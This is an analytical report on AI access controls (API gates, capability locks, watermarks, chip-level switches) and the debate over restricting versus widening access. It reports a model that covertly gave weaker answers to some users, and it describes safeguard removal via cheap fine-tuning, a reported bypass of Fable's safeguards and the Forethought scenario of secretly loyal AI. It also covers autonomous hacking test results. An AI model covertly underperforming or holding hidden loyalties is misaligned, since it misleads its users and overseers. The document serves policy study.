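# Technical controls on access to AI models as instruments of political control

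## What the controls are, and what would make one political

Companies and governments use technical controls on access to AI models to decide who can use a model, which of its abilities they get and what happens to the results. These controls range from a login page to a proposed switch inside a computer chip. Their operators mostly justify them on safety grounds, since a model that can help a bank find flaws in its software can also help a thief find them. The same controls would let an operator reward an ally, shut out a rival, identify a critic or pressure a company. People who study AI policy disagree about how far the controls can provide safety without also allowing these uses.

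### Weights, APIs and open-weight models

A trained AI model is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful answers, so they "capture what the model has learned" (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model.

A developer can keep the file on its own servers and let users send requests through an API (application programming interface), which returns only the answers. A chatbot app works in much the same way but is easier to use. The developer can also publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access between a model that no outsider can use and one whose weights, data and code are all public. It lists Anthropic's Claude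 4 as available through an API, and Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as open-weight.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists this as one of five properties that set open-weight models apart. The others are that more people can get them, users can customise them more, users can run them on their own machines, and the developer cannot monitor or moderate their use. Download sites can remove a dangerous model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real barrier to casual misuse, but removal does not affect copies that people have already saved. A company that hosts its own model can still withdraw it, and can also refuse or log requests, fix a fault for all users at once, or close an account.

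### Four places to put a control

The most familiar controls are in online services, where a provider can enforce a rule at the API, called an access gate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an example in June 2026 when it launched one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public. Separate AI systems called classifiers check its traffic for misuse. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead and the user gets a notice. The same happens to users who seem to be harvesting answers to train a competing model. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity limits lifted, went only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. This is tiered access, in which a provider sets different limits for different groups according to how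 it has vetted them. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company kept the same split for the successor models that followed by September.

Gating access also produces records. Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days. It says that it uses the data only for safety and logs every time a staff member looks at it. The records would exist even if the company broke these promises.

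A control can also be built into the model. A capability lock is training or design that keeps an ability out of reach unless an authorised user unlocks it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes one family of methods that train a network to perform well only when the user supplies a secret key. A blunter method is to remove the relevant material from the training data so that the model never learns the ability. Unlike a gate, either kind of lock is part of the model file, so in principle it could keep working after the model is published. In practice, people can retrain an open-weight model to undo many of its safeguards.

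Controls on outputs mark what a model produces without changing the model itself. A watermark is a hidden signal in a text, image or recording that shows an AI system made it. Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to the file, of how and sometimes by whom it was made. A mark that includes an account number, rather than only the words "made by AI", can be used to trace the content to a person.

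The last place where access can be controlled is the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists 20 mechanisms and rates how close each is to use. Export controls are already in use, and they require a company to get a government licence before it sells advanced chips to certain buyers abroad. A system that checks a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers could be built in the near term. Mechanisms built into a chip to restrict it after its sale still need research. In one proposed scheme, the chip would drop to 1% of its performance when its licence ran out, and whoever issued the licences would hold what Ansari calls "a single point of geopolitical leverage".

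| Where the control sits | Who operates it | What it can do to a user | Can the user see it? | How easily can the operator reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online service | The provider, sometimes on a government's orders | Refuse, weaken or reroute answers; demand identification; log use; close the account | Only if the provider chooses to show it | Easily, by a change on the provider's own servers |
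| The model | The developer, during training or design | Leave an ability missing, or locked behind a key | Often not: a locked ability can look like a missing one | A key works at once; an ability left out means retraining |
| Outputs | The developer or app that makes the content, and whoever reads the mark | Label content as AI-made; with an account identifier, trace it to a person | Metadata yes, with the right software; a hidden watermark usually not | Easily for new content; files in circulation keep their marks until someone strips them |
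| The chip | The chip maker, or a government that holds the licensing keys | Report location or use; slow or stop the chip | A slowdown yes; reporting perhaps not | A new licence could restore a chip quickly; removing the mechanism means replacing hardware, which takes years |

It matters whether users can see a control. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that a paragraph in the model's 319-page safety document disclosed another limit. When users asked for help with cutting-edge AI development, Fable would give them deliberately weaker answers without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry from researchers, including some of the company's usual allies, it apologised and made the limit visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers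 Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation that users can probe a safeguard they can see, so it has to be sturdier and takes longer to build, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. This is a respectable engineering reason, but it would justify any hidden restriction equally well, including one with a worse motive.

### Defining political control

Political control means using an access control to favour, exclude, identify or pressure people or organisations for reasons other than the risk that justified the control. Companies can do this as well as governments. For example, a company would exercise political control if it blocked a competitor's engineers and claimed the reason was safety, and some of Fable's critics suspected something close to that.

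The definition is hard to apply because it depends on the reasons for a control, which outsiders seldom see. But they can see how the control works, and four features should make them suspicious.

- **The rule turns on who someone is rather than what they do.** A filter that blocks requests for attack software treats all users alike. A nationality rule stops a foreign accountant from getting help with a spreadsheet. The US government's order of June 2026, which barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, is the case that opens RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank.
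- **The criteria are secret.** If nobody outside can read the standard, nobody can say whether the operator applied it evenly. RUSI warns that a label such as "trusted partner", meaning an organisation that gets a model or an ability before the public does, can be a political designation dressed as a technical one.
- **There is no appeal.** A control is contestable when the person it affects can learn of the decision and the reasons for it, and can have someone independent review it. A user who gets silently weakened answers fails at the first step, since they do not know that there is anything to contest.
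- **The operator uses it as leverage in an unrelated dispute.** Access comes back, or stays, if the user gives way on something that has nothing to do with the risk.

Of these features, leverage is the strongest evidence that an operator has misused a control. It is close to direct evidence, because what the operator demands for restoring access reveals why it excluded the user. Identity rules, secrecy and the lack of an appeal show only that an operator could misuse a control without anyone finding out.

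A control can have a sound safety purpose and still show some of these signs. Vetting security teams for Mythos 5 has to depend on who people are, because a defender and an attacker may type the same request. Publishing exactly how a filter works helps people get around it. A provider that discovers an attack in progress will cut off the account first and hear objections afterwards. A sign is therefore a reason to ask the operator for an explanation, and there may be a good one. A control can also be political without showing these signs. A government could write a neutrally worded rule, publish it and set up an appeals office, and the rule could still disable the one tool an opposition party relies on.

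### Two invented cases

Suppose a ministry has the power to order a provider to suspend any user who poses a security risk. A newspaper uses the provider's model to sort through leaked procurement records and prints a story that embarrasses the ministry. A week later the ministry orders the provider to close the paper's account. It cites security but gives no details and offers no review. An official then tells the editor that access could return if the paper dropped its lawsuit over a different set of documents. All four signs are present, and nothing the newspaper typed into the model would change the outcome. This is political control, even if the ministry's power was originally created for a very good purpose.

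In the harder case, a company has a model that is unusually good at virology and unlocks that ability only for laboratories in countries where a national inspectorate checks biological safety. The company turns down a well-run laboratory in a country with no inspectorate. It publishes the rule about inspectorates but keeps part of its checklist private so that applicants cannot rehearse their answers. Complaints go back to the team that made the decision.

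Here the rule depends partly on where the applicant is, the criteria are partly secret and the appeal process offers little real review. Nobody is using access as leverage, and the country serves as a proxy for something that does bear on the risk, namely whether anyone can check what the laboratory does with the answers. Whether the exclusion is political depends on what the laboratory would have to change to get in. If the company would admit it after an outside inspection, the rule is based on risk, and the exclusion is clumsy rather than political. If the company would refuse even then, or if it had quietly admitted an equally uninspected laboratory whose government was a large customer, it has some other reason. The laboratory cannot find out which is true, and an honest company cannot prove its honesty. Most real disputes are more like this one than like the newspaper's.

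### Where gated release came from

The practice is only a few years old. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights), but declined to publish it. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. The company published a much smaller version instead. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing a family of models gradually so that people could study each one before the next arrived. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August. Selected research groups got the full model early under a legal agreement, which makes them the first trusted partners in the sense used here. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated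 GPT-2. In November it published the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though one of its partners had shown that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda.

Under staged release, a developer delayed access to a model and then gave up control of it. With GPT-3, in June 2020, OpenAI kept the weights and sold use of the model through an API. It admitted only approved customers, reviewed each application before it went live and cut off uses such as spam and harassment. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights: the revenue would pay for its research, the models were too expensive for most people to run anyway, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse. Only the last concerned safety. That September, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products, while tens of thousands of others had applied for the API.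 Commercial motives and unequal access were therefore part of gated release from its first year, before any government took an interest.

Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, named the practice "structured access" and set out a theory of it in 2022. Shevlane defines it as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, designed to prevent harmful use and to stop the user from getting around the limits by modifying or reproducing the system. The user can use the system but doesn't get the information needed to rebuild it. GPT-3 meets this definition, but GPT-2 does not, because anyone with a copy of a GPT-2 model could alter it freely.

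He also acknowledged the objection that this concentrates power in the hands of developers. He replied that publishing a model gives each person the freedom to use it but no say over how others use it, and that the way to spread the developer's power is to put its decisions under wider governance by regulators or independent bodies. He added that a provider could refuse access to governments that wanted AI for political repression. That is true, but if such a government gained control of this power to refuse access, it could use it against its opponents.

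There are three main positions on that problem. The first would restrict dangerous capabilities, on the principle in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) that access should narrow as a system's capability and potential for harm increase. The second would keep access wide because gatekeepers favor themselves. According to Goldman, Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI made this charge when Anthropic limited others' use of Fable for frontier research but not its own. The third would allow control only under public rules, with decisions open to challenge, as RUSI asks. It would also require a named person to answer for each decision, as *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes for every consequential decision about AI.

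## The case for restricting dangerous capabilities

Some AI capabilities, above all in hacking and biology, can enable a very small number of people to do great harm. If one user in a million would attack a hospital's network when a model made it easy, a service with 500 million users would have 500 such people, and the good behaviour of everyone else would not make up for the harm they did. Supporters of restriction therefore want to limit who gets dangerous capabilities, since punishment comes too late. They disagree about who should set the limits. Some would leave it to developers, who know their models and can vet the people who ask to use them. Others want governments to decide, because developers are unelected and make money from releasing models.

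### What the hacking tests found

The most detailed evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished it before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

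AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. As Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the network separates its office, management and research systems, signs or encrypts internal traffic and runs software that monitors each machine for attacks. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no deliberate way in. Each model started on an attacker's computer with a network connection but no password. Its only instruction was to recover the stored, scrambled password of the research system's chief administrator.

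AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

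The test was easier than a real attack. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. AISI had turned off one of Windows' stronger protections because it clashed with the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. A misconfigured router also let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could skip the first stage of the break-in. On the other hand, AISI thinks a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is the most important figure for decisions about access.

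AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer can do. They are still relevant to the case for restriction because they show what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, or for anyone if its weights were public.

Tests on real products support the same conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges involving real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, which Irregular calls elite. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for example, the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. The company gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating,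 which AISI said its results supported.

There is less evidence of harm outside the laboratory. In September 2026 officials had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of security fixes that software makers were issuing. By late November, however, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. AI has made the familiar attacks it describes faster and cheaper, but they fall well short of what the Astra models did on Zero Energy.

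The case for restricting biological capabilities rests more on how bad the worst case would be than on anything that has happened. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects biological risks to follow the cyber ones soon. He says severe biological risks may be much harder to manage because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. A company can fix a software flaw and send the fix to every customer, but there is no equivalent for a new disease. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is also harder than testing whether it can break into a computer.

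### Why a mistake in one direction is permanent

One argument for restriction is that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. A developer that withholds a model can still release it after a delay if it proves harmless, but it cannot take back published weights if the model proves dangerous. On this argument, withholding a model is safer when nobody knows whether it is dangerous.

Testing a model before release does not remove the problem, because people can change the model afterwards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. The public may end up using thousands of altered versions that nobody has tested. Someone could also try to remove safety training through a company's own retraining service, but the company could notice and close the account.

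AISI and its US counterpart found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the leading American models at hacking, but that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot has since published the weights, TechInformed reports, under a licence that requires some large businesses to make a separate agreement. The licence is unlikely to deter criminals. Attackers already use open models, and the NCSC attributes the recent fall in their costs partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", so controls on API access can be bypassed too.

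Without a threshold for danger, the argument for restriction could justify withholding every model forever, because any model might turn out to be dangerous. Its supporters therefore have to say which models are dangerous enough to restrict, and when they would release them to the public.

### Developers as gatekeepers

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. Amodei later wrote that models like this one could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security.

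The programme is based on the idea that defenders need a head start. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to find the flaws, write fixes and get everyone to install them. A senior NCSC official argued in September that attackers can also use AI more freely than defenders can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Defenders also have many flaws to fix. The agency's head said that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received fixes for more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

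Developers cannot easily leave hacking skill out of a model. AISI sees it as a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A company that improves a model's programming will probably improve its hacking too, and must then choose who may use the model.

That choice gives the company a good deal of power. Anthropic picked the organisations that got Mythos Preview, so an organisation's chance to find its own flaws early depended on Anthropic's opinion of it. A second weakness is that the restriction covered only Anthropic's model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level, according to the title of the Decoder article, and Anthropic had no say over who would get it.

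### A three-tier scheme

In the MAIAM proposal, the SAFE AI Foundation in the United States tries to turn such choices into a general rule by dividing AI systems into three tiers.

| Tier | Main purpose | What users must provide | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Teaching and public understanding of AI | Nothing; people may use it anonymously | Open |
| AI for Exploration | Research, development and business | Registration and identity, with stricter checks for stronger systems | Open or gated |
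| Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most demanding work, in fields such as defence, finance and infrastructure | Proof of a legitimate need, with full logging of identity and use | Never public |

Four things determine a system's tier: its capability (C), how independently it can act (A), how serious the consequences are in the field where people use it (D), and its declared use and safety record (S). Each gets a score from 1 to 3, and the highest score decides:

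T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

A system that its developer offers for schools would still be in the top tier if it could, for example, rent computing power and launch copies of itself. A second formula caps the breadth of access on a scale from 0 to 1. The cap falls as capability, independence or potential consequences increase, and rises with demonstrated safety. The proposal gives no numbers for this cap, so the formula states a general principle but can't be used to set the cap for a particular system.

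Taking the highest score is cautious, but whoever assigns the scores then needs only one reason to restrict a system. The proposal lists "mass communication at scale" alongside defence and critical infrastructure among the fields that call for a higher tier. An opposition party's campaign software could therefore move up a tier, where a regulator would require its users to identify themselves and would have a record of what they did.

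MAIAM concedes that restricting the strongest systems concentrates capability in fewer hands. To counter this, it would keep the middle tier broad and admit vetted researchers and auditors to the top tier. It also concedes that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless, so the scheme would reduce the spread of dangerous models but not end it. It offers rejected applicants no appeal. Regulators such as national AI safety institutes would set the tiers, rather than developers, who could set them quickly but with no independent check. In that respect, the proposal belongs with the second version of the case.

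### The state as gatekeeper

A company that vets its own users has an interest in the outcome, because strict vetting loses it customers and strict rules for everyone can keep out smaller rivals. When Amodei called for tougher regulation in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Even a company with good motives can bind only itself. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a safety system's main purpose is to "bind the developer who would rather not be bound", which a voluntary system cannot do.

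The same article argues that hacking is the best place to start a binding system, because a model either exploits a flaw or fails to. It supports a US government plan for the National Security Agency and other agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. An intelligence agency may know which flaws hostile states are already using, which a company can't be expected to know. But a classified test makes the criterion secret, which is one of the warning signs of political control.

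Amodei proposes giving the government the power to block or reverse the release of an AI model, with limits on when it can do so. He compares AI models to aircraft, which must pass a regulator's tests before they carry passengers. A qualified third party would have to test any model that took more than a set amount of computing to train. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could use its power only if the tests found an unacceptable risk in one of these four areas, and there would have to be "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

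These limits would make it harder, though not impossible, for a government to find a pretext for punishing a company, because it would need an outside assessment of a specific danger. Every leading model now has some hacking ability, so a hostile official could always start from that, and much would depend on who chose the assessor. The essay does not say what the protective measures would be.

Amodei worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies" and cites the East India Company as a business that took on the powers of a state. He proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government is using against them. This right would be hard to combine with a top tier that admits only vetted organisations. But he also wants democracies to share advanced chips among themselves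 and deny them to adversaries, partly so that other countries find it more attractive to join the group and accept its standards. This would make access a tool of diplomacy, although he also has safety reasons for it.

### Keeping the option to stop

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) extends the argument from irreversibility beyond single models. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still stop AI development if they later decided they had to. At present they probably could, because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, a few factories make nearly all of them, and most sit in large data centres that are hard to hide. Running a finished model takes only a few chips, so it is much easier to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to control one that already exists.

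Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose this option and rates five as almost impossible to reverse. One is creating a catastrophically dangerous model, even if its developer never releases it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and one country has no known way to prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

Training methods are also improving. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the fastest rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only one within three years. At the slowest rate, this would take between ten and eleven years. Memory and other practical limits complicate this calculation, but the wide range of estimates makes the time available very uncertain.

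Barnett recommends that governments start tracking chips now, require new ones to report their location in order to work, and keep the chip industry concentrated in a few places. He also wants them to discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. He argues that these steps impose little burden today and do not commit anyone to a halt. Amodei warns against legislating ahead of the evidence, because rules written too early tend to target the wrong risks. Barnett's argument implies that waiting for proof is also risky, because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance and the evidence may arrive too late.

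His concessions are mostly about feasibility. He accepts that rival states may refuse inspections and that the public may come to depend on AI. The 15 failures he lists do not include a government turning the system against its own citizens. Yet he notes that largely the same machinery would work for slowing, steering or halting AI. A small firm that had to rent its computing power would also depend on a provider that the state could pressure.

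### Where the two versions collide

The first version relies on the developer's judgement as the safeguard, while the second sees it as part of the problem. Barnett includes the growing influence of AI companies among the 15 failures he lists, because he expects them to lobby against restraint. Shevlane's point that a developer could refuse a repressive government is weaker under the second version, because that government could block the developer's releases.

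The conflict became practical two days after Amodei published his essay, when the US government imposed a nationality ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a serious way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the company "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

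Sacks described Anthropic as putting sales before safety, which is an argument for state control, while Anthropic's account suggested that the government had acted arbitrarily, which is an argument for leaving control with developers. An independent assessment of the kind Amodei had proposed might have settled whether the flaw was serious, but the law did not require one. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, concluded that Congress would have to set proper standards and a defined process if the government meant to switch models on and off.

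## The case for wide access

Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about who should have decided what happened to Fable 5. Supporters of wide access distrust both possible decision-makers. They expect that anyone with the power to cut people off from powerful AI will eventually use it for other purposes, so they would prefer that nobody had that power.

Wide access can mean publishing a model's weights, selling the model to everyone on the same terms, or sharing a model withheld from the public with several independent bodies so that no single group has it alone. The four main arguments for wide access do not all require open weights, and some of their supporters would accept narrow restrictions.

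### Power over people who depend on a model

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use the term "chokepoint effect" for the power a state gains by controlling a part of a network that others cannot do without. A standard example is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments. When SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 to comply with European sanctions, the banks had no good substitute. The effect occurs only when the excluded party depends on the service and cannot get it elsewhere.

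Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* applies the idea to President Trump's executive order on AI of June 2026. Its "Chokepoint State" is a government that increasingly organises itself around controlling chokepoints so that it can reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. Under the order, the National Security Agency uses its classified hacking test to decide whether an unreleased model is a "covered frontier model". The developer gives the government 30 days with such a model before any trusted partner gets it, and the government and developer then choose those partners together. The order contains no criteria for choosing them and sets no date by which everyone else must get the model, so in principle the government and developer could restrict it to trusted partners indefinitely.

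Because the order is voluntary, the argument depends on companies choosing to take part. The Just Security article argues that they would do so out of self-interest, because the leading firms would help write the rules and could keep smaller competitors out, but it concedes that the order may have no effect. Within a day of the order, one law firm was urging companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves for trusted-partner status. This shows that its lawyers expect good relations with officials to matter, but not that any official has granted the status as a favour.

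A company can control a chokepoint without government help. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) reports that closed models have about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, even though open ones are often cheaper and increasingly comparable. It attributes this to lock-in, citing the hundreds of applications that faced a costly move when OpenAI changed how programs connected to GPT-3.5. But customers may also choose closed models for their quality or convenience, so market share alone does not show that they are locked in. A business that could switch providers within a week has little to fear from any one of them, and more to fear from a government that can give orders to them all.

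A downloaded model protects its user better because nobody can revoke the copy. But the user still needs computers to run it, and Brookings says three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a study that found public cloud regions (clusters of data centres for rent) in only 39 countries. Only 30 of those countries had regions with GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. China and the United States together had 49 GPU regions, and the rest of the world had 52.

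Publishing weights does not spread these chips, but it lets a university or a ministry run a smaller model on ordinary servers and adapt it to local needs. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, therefore sees open-weight models as one of the main ways for poorer countries to have AI under their own control. How much independence this gives them depends on how far the models they can run lag behind the best closed ones.

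### Seizing power without help

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove an old obstacle to seizing power. A coup needs soldiers to carry it out and officials to keep the country running afterwards, and they can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a very small group could take over without their consent, even in an established democracy.

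The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only that leader. The head of an AI company could build secretly loyal systems that would pass security tests and act on that loyalty later. Or a few officials or executives could have sole use of AI with superhuman abilities in weapons development, planning, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power until they could stage a coup. This last route bears most directly on access.

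The argument assumes AI that is more capable than people across a broad range of work. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy shows that AI can already carry out one difficult part of such a plan, breaking into a network, without human help. But a group would need much more than network access to hold a capital city. It would also need to keep its lead over competitors. OpenAI soon matched the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, and a group whose competitors catch up that quickly has little time to act. The danger would grow if one company used AI to speed up its own research and pulled far ahead.

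The paper calls for AI companies to enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their strongest models with several independent parties. It calls for governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading AI projects and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Most of these measures would not change public access, and a developer could share a model with several independent parties without publishing it.

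Publishing a model's weights would end exclusive access to it, but would help attackers as well as watchdogs. It would also leave a government with an advantage over its opponents if it had more computing power. A government that could run a million copies of the model could get a thousand times as much work done as opponents who could run only a thousand copies. The opponents would at least know what the model could do, which would help them recognise a plot.

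### A system of control that nobody could undo

One of the main arguments for restriction is that nobody can take back published weights. Some supporters of wide access reply that strict worldwide control of computing power, imposed to slow or stop AI development, could be permanent too.

Such a regime would have to reach almost everyone who buys or uses large numbers of AI chips, so whoever ran it would control computing power that much of the economy needed. A ruler who captured it could deny that power to opponents and keep it for the army and the police. Dictatorships have often fallen because a foreign rival defeated them or their own officials deserted them. A worldwide regime might leave no rival outside it, and the Forethought report explains how a ruler could manage without the officials, so authoritarian rule could last indefinitely.

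AI chips do all kinds of work for all kinds of people, and nobody has found a way to pick out only the dangerous computations and leave the rest private. Strict control would therefore mean watching a great many people who had done nothing wrong. Those who favour it sometimes compare AI chips to uranium, which governments already control closely. But uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can check that a power station does not divert its fuel, and they do not have to watch the households that use the electricity.

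The conclusion depends on the regime being strict, worldwide and controlled by only a few actors. The first steps Barnett proposes are milder, but he recommends keeping the chip industry concentrated, which would make stricter control easier to impose later. A system in which several rival states had to agree to each restriction would be harder for one ruler to capture.

No such regime exists, so nobody has good evidence of how likely it is to be captured. Still, the argument weakens the claim that restriction is the cautious choice when the danger is uncertain, because restricting too much or too little could be a permanent mistake. The argument is stronger against some controls than others. Some people who make it accept rules that require chip sellers to check who their customers are, as well as certain export controls.

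### Defending society against capable models

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want to make resilience central to managing AI's risks, and call it the most neglected part of that effort today. Resilience is a society's ability to absorb an attack or an accident and keep functioning. Measures that build it include early warning systems, faster adoption of AI by defenders and legal protection for whistleblowers.

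Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, policies that limit how many actors can get powerful AI. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so a government would need ever harsher rules to get the same effect.

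They also argue that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If thousands of applications rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And a society that counted on keeping a model secret would be badly prepared if the weights leaked.

The essay's arguments about particular dangers are weaker. It says that restricting dangerous materials and equipment protects against biological attacks whether or not the attacker uses AI. That is true if attackers lack materials, but if they lack skill, a model that supplied it would increase the danger even with the same controls on materials. On hacking, the essay argues that automated searches for software flaws tend to favour defenders, and that restriction would be counterproductive "unless this offense-defense balance changes". The rise in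 AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November suggests that the balance may have changed, at least temporarily. Defenders outside programmes such as Project Glasswing would still need strong models to find their own flaws, so a badly designed restriction could leave them worse off.

The position is also in tension with itself. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the pace of human and organisational change, more than AI's capabilities, will determine how fast AI transforms society. But a hospital that takes years to adopt useful software will probably also take years to replace insecure software, while a criminal gang can start using a new model the day it is released. If institutions adapt slowly, that is a reason to delay a dangerous release while they prepare.

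Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models partly because competition spreads power, but they accept that open releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens disputes that AI resembles earlier technologies and considers better governance urgent. Someone who shared that view could oppose open releases and still support most of the resilience programme, since early warning and greater technical expertise in government would help in either case.

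### Where restricted users go

Restricting access could also make people less safe by reducing what regulators know about how AI is used. Gomes argues that if governments limit access without offering a supervised alternative, users will turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips and providers in countries with weaker rules.

Evidence suggests that people evade access controls. Between October 2024 and May 2025, one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips before US authorities dismantled it. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and free software let people run many of them on home computers, where no provider could monitor their use.

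This does not show that restriction reduces safety overall. That would be true only if the extra harm done by people who moved out of sight exceeded the harm that the restriction prevented, and Gomes estimates neither. A smuggler who has to falsify shipping papers probably gets fewer chips and pays more for them. The employees in the Gartner survey were using public tools against company policy, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how many would-be attackers would find a replacement for a model they had lost.

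Gomes makes a better case that closing a model does not by itself make it safe. He cites researchers who used OpenAI's own retraining service to undo a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. OpenAI can stop this kind of retraining only if it detects it.

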